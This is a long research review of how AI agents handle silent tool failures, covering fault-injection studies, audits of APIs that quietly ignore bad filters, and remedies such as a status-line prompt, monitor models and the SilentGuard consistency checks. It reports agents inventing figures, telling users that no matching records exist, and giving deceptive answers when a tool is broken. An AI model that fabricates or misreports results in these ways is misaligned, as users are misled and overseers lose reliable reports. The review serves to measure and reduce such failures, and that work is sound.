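Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a problem separately from whether they answered correctly, because an agent can notice a problem and still give a wrong answer, or miss it and get the right answer by luck. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test with simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. Six models ran 1,920 trials. Most trials included one planned fault, after which the tools worked normally again.

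Three of the faults came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, silent corruption, the call succeeded but the software changed the result, for instance by raising or lowering a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A judge model read the call, the result and the agent's next words, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

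Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with silent corruption. The rates for the three kinds of error message were within a point of one another, even though the messages call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result.

The 58.8% figure overstates how often the agents detected corrupted results, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in the same share of corrupted trials for unrelated reasons, they detected only about 44% of the remaining corrupted results. The same correction lowers the figure for error messages to about 88%.

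Nobody could have caught every corruption. An attentive agent can spot Kraishan's example of a fuel level higher than the tank can hold. But if the software changes a fuel level from 30 litres to 40, the result may contain no clue of the error. The study doesn't separate corruptions that left a clue from those that left none, so it can't show how much better a perfect agent would have done.

The measure is fairly noisy. The judge agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of 92 trials. Kraishan also excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the tool in question.

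Corruption did little damage to the final state of the environment. The faulted runs ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% for two clean runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. But comparing final states misses errors in values that the agent only reads, which change what it tells the user without changing the database. The Monday report would pass such a test because the agent sent one email to the right person and altered no orders, and the comparison would not cover the $32,000 figure.

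### How a wrong value reaches later calls

When an agent needs one tool's result as input for the next, a bad value can spread before it reaches any answer. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) followed such values through long tasks in a simulated retail company with 1,665 tools. An agent might need an order number to find a shipment, and the shipment to find a refund. The software replaced some of the necessary tools with broken ones but always left at least one working route to the answer. One broken tool returned an error message, while another reported success and gave a wrong value, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund.

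Across four models, agents put the wrong value into a later tool call after 42.2% of these silent failures. The figure was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents never did this when the tool returned an error message. The benchmark's software can reject a call whose arguments come from an unreliable tool because it has a list of bad values to check against, which a real service would not have.

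Even after a tool returned an explicit error, some agents kept searching for tools that would use the information it should have supplied, instead of looking for another way to do the task. They kept the bad value out of later calls but still followed a plan that depended on the missing information.

Changing only the form of a tool result can disturb an agent's later steps. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) renamed fields or damaged the format of tool results, and GPT-3.5-Turbo strayed from the task in about 19% of cases. When they deleted a detail from the user's request, it did so in about 58%. The models tested are old, and a current one may cope better with an unfamiliar field name.

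With some tools broken, the models in Liu and colleagues' retail tasks also differed in how their failed runs ended. GPT-5.4 said in 80.6% of its failures that it could not determine the answer. The benchmark counts this as giving up, because the prompt had stated that every task was solvable, but the sales director would prefer it to a false figure. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85.1% of its failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 71.7%.

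Choosing a model by its record in a single test is risky. In RetryRealistic, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only about one in six of its failed runs, but a different version of the same model gave a wrong value in about two thirds of its failures in the retail tasks.

### Whether reasoning helps

Kaynar and colleagues reran their four agents without step-by-step reasoning, so they went straight to the next action. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. Fabrication increased for every model and every type of fault, which suggests that writing out a line such as "this result looks incomplete" gives an agent a chance to act on it.

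Kraishan found a seemingly opposite result when comparing three reasoning models, which think at length before they reply, with ordinary models from the same families. Over 450 matched trials, the reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally well.

The two experiments compare different things. RetryRealistic compares agents that write out some reasoning with agents that write nothing between actions. The other study compares models that deliberate privately at length with ordinary models, which were told to work step by step and could write short, visible comments on each result.

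The studies' different measures may matter even more. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, while Kraishan counted what agents said right after a result, so Kraishan's count treats an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it as having missed it. A reasoning model may do more of its checking without reporting it. Its more frequent changes of plan would fit that explanation, but they would also fit Kraishan's explanation that longer deliberation helps a model think of alternatives more than it helps it check a value.

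The evidence against reasoning models is also thin. The gap was clear only for the Qwen pair, at 16.6 points. The 6.2-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking disappeared under a different statistical model. The DeepSeek gap was within the range of chance, and DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. An operator can reasonably conclude that cutting out written reasoning to save money is a bad idea, but using a reasoning model doesn't remove the need to check the data.

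### Broken tools in laboratory tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, says that earlier models had invented information when a tool was unreliable. While training GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. In a test with a broken web browser, GPT-5's thinking version gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3.

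The fall from 61% to 11% is the best sign that training can change this behaviour. But the test closely resembles the training, and the broken browser returns an explicit error. A model that has learned to report error codes may still treat half a table of orders as complete when the tool returns no error.

Progress on the test then slowed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. These appear to be the newest published figures from a laboratory's broken-tool test, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

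In a test described in the same document, OpenAI asked models questions about a chart but removed the image. When the prompt also demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered anyway in 88.8% of cases, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser formats the figure was 54%. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the model prioritizing the format over admitting that it could not answer. Instructions for scheduled jobs carry the same risk. If the wholesaler's instruction were "reply with the total only", honestly reporting a failure would break the instruction, and the agent would be under similar pressure to produce a number.

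OpenAI has also looked at deception outside staged breakdowns. Before GPT-5.2's release, software that reads a model's reasoning flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses in real use as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The category includes lying about what a tool returned, but also overconfidence and invented citations. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations typical of recent use, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This method is closer to ordinary use than disabling a browser, but it tests broken tools only when the sampled conversations include them.

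### Why declared errors still produced false answers

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after declared errors when they used their deployment prompt. But declared errors led to fabrication in 6.1% to 15.3% of runs in RetryRealistic, and the rate was still 9.1% with OpenAI's broken browser.

The tasks explain part of the difference. When a single lookup fails, the agent has nothing to report except the error. In RetryRealistic, an agent that can't read one file can open another, and if it picks the wrong file or column, it may confidently report a wrong figure. The questions in OpenAI's test require web browsing, but a model may still recall a plausible answer from its training and present it as if it had looked it up, which it can't do for a fictional bank account.

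Another part comes from the grading, because Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong value as fabricated. That would include an arithmetic mistake made after the agent had worked around the fault. A locked database opens again on half of the retries, so some of the 6.1% for that fault may be ordinary mistakes. The researchers also ran every task without a fault, and the error rate in those runs would show how many mistakes were ordinary, but they report only the faulted runs.

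Finally, fabrication rates differed by model. When the researchers replaced the payload with a plain denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in a third of runs, and the other two models averaged about 15%. Turning silent failures into declared ones should therefore help most with a capable model, though even then an operator can't count on eliminating fabrication.

### How the choice of faults sets the overall rate

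The overall percentages in these studies depend heavily on which faults the experimenters chose. Sethi and colleagues report dishonest answers after 14.1% of failures, averaged over eight failure types that they made equally common, six of them silent. The same model with the same prompt would be dishonest after about 2% of failures if nine in ten were declared errors, and after 45% if every failure were a redacted value.

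For this reason, the rates for single fault types are more useful than the totals, but they still describe only the models tested. None of the agents in these studies ran on the strongest models available at the end of 2026. DeepSeek-V4's results suggest that newer models may notice more faults, but its 27.2% on partial data is a reason not to assume so.

The rates also cover only cases where a tool has already failed, and failures don't always occur at random. Suppose the wholesaler's database cut off its reply in one randomly chosen week out of fifty. At the 38.3% rate that Kaynar and colleagues measured, the sales director would receive a false total about once every two and a half years. But if the cause is a limit of 100 orders per page, the first reply will be incomplete every Monday once the company regularly takes more than 100 orders a week. At the same rate, she would receive about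 20 false totals a year.

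## Audits of real services that agents use as tools

An auditor sends requests to real services and examines the replies, without injecting faults. Three audits published between September and November 2026 found services that discard part of a request, or leave out part of the answer, and still report success.

### Four searches for vice presidents

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo, Ye and Dang sent four requests to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. The service uses "vp" for a vice president and "51,200" for a company with 51 to 200 employees.

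| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

All four replies came with HTTP 200 and no error. The service doesn't recognise "vice_president", so it returned zero people, and an agent could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When the size filter had a hyphen instead of a comma, the count was 160,884, the same as with no size filter, so the service had ignored the filter. More than four in five of those people work at companies of the wrong size. A careful reader might question the zero but is less likely to question 160,884, which looks like an ordinary search result.

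The probe, also called SilentProbe, automates this comparison. For each parameter, it makes a base call without the parameter, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value of the kind a model might write, such as a synonym or a different date format. It then compares the number of results and the first five rows across the three calls.

| Reply to the altered value | Verdict |
|---|---|
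| An error | Honest error |
| Same as for the valid value | The service understood the variant |
| Empty, though the valid value gives results | Silent empty |
| Same as for the base call | Silent drop: the service discarded the filter |
| Anything else | Silent coercion: the service read the value as something else |

The comparison works only if the valid value changes the result, so Li and colleagues excluded the 42 of 135 parameters for which it did not. Some of those may be filters that the service always ignores, so the method probably undercounts silent drops. They also made each base call twice because live data changes. For example, one query returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042.

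### Rules in a schema and rules in a sentence

A tool's schema can list the values a parameter accepts, so that software can reject anything else. Many publishers instead describe these values in prose, which no validator can enforce. Li and colleagues analysed 2,501 public interface descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5% of the parameters list their accepted values, and 15.2% have any rule that software can check. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appears only in prose.

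Most of the other 84.8% of parameters are less worrying than they sound, since a field such as a customer's name needs no list of accepted values. A cautious text search found rules stated only in prose for at most about 2.4% of parameters. Such rules are therefore rare among parameters, though they appear in many services.

Li and colleagues then tried 219 altered values on 71 parameters from 27 vendors. The services interpreted 47 of them correctly. Of the remaining 172, 111 were covered by a schema rule that software could check, and all of these produced an explicit error. The other 61 were covered only by a rule written in prose, and 44 of them failed silently.

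The 111 errors are weaker evidence about vendors than they seem. Every request went through Monid, a service that offers many vendors' interfaces through one account, and Monid's validator raised 110 of the errors before the request reached a vendor. Those 110 errors show that a validator enforces machine-readable rules. An agent that calls the same vendors directly might still get a silent failure.

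In the paper's breakdown by vendor, three vendors account for more than half of the 44 silent failures. (The breakdown totals 254 alterations, not 219, perhaps because it includes some that the main count excludes.) The results for one of the three are the best evidence that the form of the rule matters more than the vendor. All 12 alterations to its parameters with prose-only rules failed silently, while all 12 to its parameters with checkable rules produced errors.

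All four SilentProbe researchers are affiliated with Monid. They disclose this and argue that the results make vendors look bad and don't flatter their own service. But the finding that a validator in front of the vendors catches every checkable mistake is also a reason to buy such a service. The analysis of public documents doesn't depend on Monid, and the live tests would be cheap to repeat, since the whole study cost under $8.

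### What the agents told users

Twelve models then used live services whose rules were written only in prose. When a parameter's description listed every accepted term, the models' requests failed silently in 9 of 178 attempts. When the description was only "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which names one of eighteen accepted terms, the requests failed in all 88 attempts.

Li and colleagues also let the agents finish their answers, and 94 runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of these runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. One agent answered that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies". In 12% of the runs, the agent invented a figure, such as 120,000 people in human resources. Most answers included some warning.

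Only 11 of the 94 runs included a second attempt with a different value, and none succeeded. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service lists them under "it". Another agent dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered results.

A false result of zero is harder to spot on a narrow question than on a broad one, such as how many engineers America has. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed data from a simulated factory. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent made up an identifier for the station, got no rows back and reported that quality there was excellent. In a later test with 72 tool calls, the model, Qwen3-32B, invented 43% of the identifiers.

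### Putting the vocabulary in the schema

Li and colleagues fixed this by listing the accepted department terms in the schema. That change alone cut silent failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Across all the tests with such lists, models wrote a value outside the list in only 3 of 395 calls, and a validator can reject those.

Even when a search returns people, they may be the wrong ones. The researchers had to discover the department terms by trial and error, and their published list includes "it", "product" and "research" but no term for engineering. A model asked to find engineers had to use a related term, and SilentProbe can't detect a well-formed request for the wrong thing.

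Li and colleagues found this problem in a car-listing service whose description listed the possible conditions as "used or new". The service also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but when a user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The searches returned plausible cars and no error. Adding the full list of conditions to the schema fixed this too. This fix depends on a complete list, which the service's owner is best placed to write.

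A valid schema isn't necessarily useful. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen Model Context Protocol servers. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal schema error. But a schema that describes a department only as "text" is valid, and it would accept all of the failed department searches.

### Scientific databases behind wrappers

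A tool can return an incomplete reply even when the agent's request is fine. Singh and colleagues looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects agents to scientific databases. Each request passes through a wrapper, a small piece of code written for ToolUniverse, and then through the database's API to the database. They counted a failure as silent only if the call appeared to succeed and nobody had adequately disclosed what was missing.

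A language model read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for 63 databases and suggested possible failures. Software turned the suggestions into queries for an agent, and another model judged the results. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

| Where the failure arose | Confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | 52 | Expression Atlas returns gene activity values without their unit |
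| Wrapper | 25 | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a genome database, drops quality measures that the API returns |
| Database, agent or undetermined | 14 | An agent took a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas for a plain count |

The agent received the correct score, 500, but misread it. The score was on a logarithmic scale, −10 log₁₀(*q*), where *q* estimates the risk of a false discovery, so 500 meant *q* = 10⁻⁵⁰, an extremely strong result.

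Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. Search limits also caused problems. A search of EMDB, which holds more than 61,000 records of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 results, and an agent may describe them as all the matches. The wrapper has to pass on the missing field, or at least mark the result as incomplete, because listing accepted values in a schema wouldn't help.

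The 91 failures are 46% of the test cases, but this is a poor estimate of how often ToolUniverse fails, because the tests targeted suspected faults. The small number of agent errors also doesn't show that agents are reliable, because a search for mismatches between documents and interfaces will mostly find faults in interfaces.

Some of the 91 are also just features that are missing. For example, KEGG, a database of biological pathways, offers mapping tools on its website but not through its API. An agent that reports it can't use these tools has not failed silently.

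### Misnamed filters at fifteen research services

Dip and colleagues tested a simpler mistake. They sent each of 15 public research APIs a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and versions with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. At NCBI, a US government source of genetic data, the species goes inside the search text, as "human[orgn]". The service ignores the separate parameter "organism=human", even though it looks reasonable.

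Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. Four of them show the range:

| Service | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| NCBI (genes) | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 2 |

The overcount is bigger when a service ignores a narrower filter, because that filter should have removed more records. ChEMBL's handling is no worse than iNaturalist's. If anything, the iNaturalist error is more dangerous, because 18,185 sightings is a plausible count.

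Three services also ignored a typo in the value of a valid filter, such as a malformed date. Of the 14 services the researchers could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without an error, as the wholesaler's order database did. One of those six, ClinicalTrials.gov, had rejected the misnamed filters, so it raises the number of services with at least one silent fault to 11.

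OpenAlex and Crossref, two large catalogues of research papers, and openFDA, the US drug regulator's data service, rejected every kind of mistake. Strict handling is therefore practical for a big public service with many kinds of callers.

### The case for lenient services

Most services that ignore bad input do so on purpose. *You Can REST Now* (2024) attributes this to the robustness principle, an old rule of internet design that software should be strict in what it sends and tolerant in what it accepts. The paper describes a program that uses a language model to work out how web APIs behave. The program sometimes mistook an invented parameter for a real one because the service had accepted it.

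Under FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, servers should by default ignore search parameters they don't support. HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, gives two reasons. Software between the caller and the server may add parameters that the caller doesn't control, and the server's reply contains a link that shows which parameters it used.

Programmers argued about this default after Cox (2020) asked, in *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted*, why a mistaken filter had returned every record of that type. Lloyd McKenzie replied that leniency saves work for programs that talk to many different servers. When a server doesn't support a filter, the program has to filter the records itself, but if the server ignores the filter instead of rejecting it, the program doesn't have to rewrite the query first. Another participant added that ignoring a filter can return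 too many records but never too few.

Chris Moesel called the default dangerous in healthcare. If a program asks for confirmed diagnoses and the server ignores that filter, the program may receive diagnoses that doctors have ruled out. Paul Church reported that most developers found the behaviour confusing, so Google's health-record store had added an option to be strict by default.

OpenStack, a project that makes software for running data centres, requires servers to return an error when a query parameter is invalid. OpenDev's *Add guideline for invalid query parameters* gives the example of a caller who types "nmae=foo" instead of "name=foo". A server that ignored the typo would return everything. In the Launchpad bug report that led to the rule, one contributor had first wanted to ignore bad parameters but changed their mind because of the bug.

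Internet engineers have also become warier of software that silently accepts faulty input. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), writing for the Internet Architecture Board in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that this hides mistakes until other software depends on them. They still allow for some flexibility, for instance in web pages that beginners write by hand. They also argue that a standard should specify how to handle errors instead of leaving each programmer to guess.

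McKenzie's argument is reasonable for a program whose author has read the standard and written code to filter out the extra records, but it is much weaker for agents. Too many records can produce a false answer as easily as too few, and an agent that asks only for a total receives no records to filter. A later draft of HL7's health standard requires callers to check which parameters the server used, but a model may never do this, or the harness may cut that information from the reply.

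The health standard offers a good compromise by letting a caller add a header, "Prefer: handling=strict", to ask for an error whenever the server doesn't recognise a parameter. A mediator could add it to every call without involving the model, while older programs keep the lenient behaviour they expect. But servers may ignore the header, so the mediator should also compare the filters it sent with those the server reports having used.

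### Errors that an agent can act on

A service that rejects invalid requests also needs to explain what was wrong, so that an agent can correct its request without guessing. In Li and colleagues' tests, Monid named the faulty parameter and its legal values in all 113 of its rejections, while all 14 rejections from vendors read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

An agent can sometimes correct a failed call by guessing. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models in simulated services. When the model had sent a number in the wrong format, it recovered in 83% of trials after the message "Operation failed." More detailed messages made no real difference, because the mistake was visible in the model's own call. But when a service accepts only terms from a hidden vocabulary, the call doesn't show which term would work.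 For example, nothing about the rejected term "cybersecurity" suggests that the service expects "it".

An error message that suggests a step the agent can't take can be worse than one that suggests nothing. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular Model Context Protocol servers. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and half of those steps depended on something the server couldn't know about the caller, such as whether it could open a terminal. When a login had expired, the models recovered in 82% of trials if the message gave only the cause, but in 45% if it also told them to run a terminal command, which they couldn't do. The recovery rate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models tested, fell from 75% to 6%, even though it had a login tool it could have used.

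### How often agents make such calls

A silent fault can mislead a user only if the agent sends a request that the service mishandles, the service doesn't report the problem, and the agent passes on the result. Audits measure how services respond to such requests, but not how often agents send them in ordinary work.

Li and colleagues worded their tasks to avoid the vendors' own terms, so their finding that agents falsely reported "no such people" in 41% of runs applies only when an agent has already run into a mismatch in terms. Dip and colleagues found that unprotected agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs when the documentation contained a wrong filter name, and a correct count in 92.1% of runs when the documentation was correct. The overall error rate would depend on how often real documentation is wrong, which they didn't measure.

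The nearest figure on hallucinated tool calls is for coding agents. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs and found at least one such call in 43.9% of them, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task. But a coding agent usually gets an error when it tries to open a file that doesn't exist, so these figures don't apply to services that accept bad requests without returning an error.

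Audit results also depend on which services are tested. Only 48.8% of Afsar's randomly drawn servers started, compared with 66.7% of 24 hand-picked ones. Li and colleagues tested only services available through Monid for at most two cents a call. Neither they nor Dip and colleagues sent requests that change data, although an ignored filter on a request to delete records could do far more damage than a wrong count.

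An operator with one scheduled job doesn't need a general rate, because the job makes nearly the same calls every week. The wholesaler could run its order query with and without the dates. If both runs return the same number of orders, the database isn't filtering by date, unless it holds only a week's orders.

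## Controlled trials of remedies: prompts, monitors and enforced checks

A harness can run a comparison like that during the job. If the two counts suggest a fault, either the model or the harness has to decide whether the sales director gets the figure. In most published trials the model decides, guided by a prompt or a warning. In a few, the harness holds the figure back whatever the model writes.

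### A status line before the answer

The simplest remedy that worked is a short addition to the prompt. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. It had to choose FAILED if the tool had returned an error, nothing, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape. They picked this wording from five candidates using half of their subject areas, then tested it once on the other half.

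The new instruction reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% across the 688 lookups that could not succeed. It made 92 dishonest answers honest and one honest answer dishonest. Two other instructions also told the model to check the result but not what to write if the check failed, and with these, 4.51% and 6.54% of answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering. However, the new instruction also describes what a failed result looks like, which may explain part of its advantage.

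The same text also helped, though less, when used with the prompts of three agent frameworks. On the held-out subject areas, dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

A harness can find the status line with a simple text search. More than 99.6% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while almost half of the responses without the line contained fabrications. A missing line is therefore a good reason to stop the report.

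Every tool reply in the trial was useless, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how many good replies the instruction would lead an agent to reject.

### Why similar instructions did little elsewhere

Kaynar and colleagues added a clause to their agents' prompt telling them to report when data was unavailable and never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of faulted runs. The clause helped when the tool declared its error. For permission errors, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. For partial data, however, it went from 38% to 40%.

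Dip and colleagues tested a more explicit caution prompt. It warned that an API can report success and return wrong data, and it told the agent to say that it could not determine the count if it could not confirm the result. The share of wrong answers fell only slightly, from 74.0% to 73.3%.

Like the status line, this prompt named an alternative to answering, but the agents in the two trials saw different kinds of bad data. Most of the bad replies in the status-line trial were visibly wrong, such as "[REDACTED]" in place of a bank balance. In the caution-prompt trial, the API misapplied the request and returned an ordinary-looking number. A model can follow an instruction to reject bad data only if it can tell that the data is bad. On the Monday with the missing page, the agent would receive 100 well-formed orders and probably write "retrieval_status: OK" above the $32,000.

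Prompts work better when the model can check a result against its own knowledge. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, swapped correct tool results for plausible wrong ones. The 14 models they tested passed on the wrong content in an average of 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from another model's summary, and 35.5% when it came from a program doing arithmetic. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, and even wrote down the correct value, before giving the user the wrong one without a warning. Telling the models to verify results lowered these rates for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct. But the models could solve 85.3% of the arithmetic problems without any tool, and they would have no such knowledge of a wholesaler's orders.

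*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on quiz questions and found the same limit. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with good search results, 22.3 with none, and 4.7 with text from the wrong pages. Ignoring the wrong pages would therefore have raised its score a lot, but only to the level it reached without search. Sceptical prompts brought modest gains, and repeating the query often left the agent with the answer it would have given without search. An agent reporting last week's sales has no such answer, so it has to find another query that works or say that it failed.

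### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second language model that watches the agent work. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent advice up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks, and ordinary code does most of the work:

1. Recalculation. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code works it out again from the rows the tools returned and objects if the answer differs.
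2. Grounding. Code picks out the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output. The recalculation has to come before this objection, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
3. Restatement. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again.
4. Drift. A language model decides whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

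The agent receives an objection as advice and may revise and resubmit its answer once. The objection does not block the answer, so the agent's model still determines the final version.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Some of the gain may come from good advice rather than the checks, because the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. The two Llama agents, which had the lowest scores, improved most. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19% correct to 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The recalculation misread some tasks, such as those that asked for a total in another unit, and rejected correct answers.

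An earlier version used a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The researchers moved most of the checking into code because a model judges answers poorly when it cannot see the correct one.

The monitor did little to prevent fabrication when tools returned partial data. The rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check it was 40.7%. The monitor starts supervising only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The final checks don't help much either, because they compare the answer with the partial data the tools returned. The wrong Monday report would pass them, since adding up the 100 orders again gives $32,000, the same figure appears in the adding tool's output, and the answer addresses the right question.

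### Warnings that list other tools

A monitor can also comment on a tool result as soon as it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that first records what was true in every run where the tools worked. The resulting rules might be that a price is always positive, that a reply repeats the order number in the request, or that an order's status comes from a short list. If a later result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and attaches a note, which the agent can ignore, with the broken rule and a list of tools that could do the same step.

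The notes helped on ToolMaze, a benchmark of long tool workflows with planted faults. Across four models, agents completed 90 of 320 faulted workflows with the notes and 35 without them. In a simulated shop, one model completed 55 of 100 tasks with the notes and 41 without them. All of that gain came from tasks where a reply contained an impossible order status. When the fault was a payment that no longer matched the item prices, the agent completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the notes.

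The list of tools mattered most. Agents that received the warning without the list did no better than agents with no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. A precise description of the fault had no detectable advantage over a general caution. For the order query, adding "request page 2" is therefore likely to help more than carefully describing what is missing.

In an audit on ToolMaze, the learned rules caught 79.6% of the silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of good results. They caught only about 46% of faults based on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the kinds of rule the software learns. In one run of that test, they caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a structured value but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text.

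False alarms can also do damage. In 114 pairs of runs with working tools, the notes turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. On Panthi and Abdelfattah's central estimates, the notes never do net harm, however rare faults are, but on their most pessimistic estimates, at least 32% of runs would need to contain a fault before the notes did more good than harm. Few operators would keep a tool that unreliable, so the case for the notes depends on the central estimates being about right.

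When Dip and colleagues tried the same method on counting tasks, 72.2% of answers were still wrong. The learned rules flagged 3.5% of faulted runs and 6.2% of clean ones. A wrong count is usually a positive whole number in the expected field, so it doesn't break any of the rules.

### An exact test for a count

To expose a wrong count, Dip and colleagues' harness, SilentGuard, sends extra queries to the same API and checks whether the answers fit together. If *A* and *B* are conditions and *N* is the number of matching records, then

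*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

because every record that meets *A* either meets *B* or doesn't. Suppose the director asks how many of last week's orders customers have paid for. The database holds 200 orders from last week, 150 of them paid, and 9,000 orders in all, 7,000 of them paid.

| What the database does | Last week, paid | Last week, not paid | Last week, all | Do the counts add up? |
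|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both filters | 150 | 50 | 200 | Yes |
| Ignores the payment filter | 200 | 200 | 200 | No, 400 is not 200 |
| Ignores the date filter | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | Yes |

A database that ignores the date filter passes this test even though its count is badly wrong. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for every condition. Last week's paid orders plus the paid orders from all other weeks should equal all paid orders. A database that ignores dates returns 7,000 for each of these three queries, so the first two add up to 14,000 instead of 7,000 and the database fails the test. Each condition requires two extra queries.

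The test also reveals a capped total. If the database never reports more than 100 matches, the counts for last week are 100 paid, 50 not paid and 100 in all, although the first two add up to 150.

When the answer is a list of records, the harness checks that every record meets the filter, that none appears twice, and that the list's length equals the total the API reports. That last check would catch the missing page of orders if the database reports the correct total. The researchers judged from the documentation of 13 public APIs that 61 of 84 operations allow some exact check of this kind. The 61 include none of the five operations that change data.

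### When to release, withhold or warn

SilentGuard releases a result that passes all its checks. If a check fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if it passes. If that also fails, the harness either withholds the result or releases it with a warning, depending on how likely the check is to raise a false alarm.

For a rule learned from *n* good examples without an exception, Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), so a rule that held 18 times gets an estimate of 5%. They set the estimate to zero for exact identities, because these hold for any API that applies its filters correctly. When a check fails, SilentGuard withholds the value if the check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and otherwise warns. A learned rule would need 98 good examples to reach that cutoff. The best-supported rule in their trials had 52, so SilentGuard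 withheld values when exact checks failed and only warned when learned rules failed.

The harness withholds a count by removing it from the reply before the model sees it and adding a note not to guess. If the agent answers with an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined. A verified count must also come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without that rule, an agent could get a valid count of all last week's orders and report it as the number of paid orders.

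### Evidence, permission and enforcement

SilentGuard combines several changes, so Dip and colleagues tested them separately. In their benchmark, agents counted the matching entries in a catalogue of 400 records. The catalogue server misapplied queries in one of six ways, reported success and repeated the fault on every call. The table gives averages for seven open models. The "test" is the set of extra queries, and the judge is a separate language model that rates each result.

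| Remedy | Uses the test? | Who decides | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
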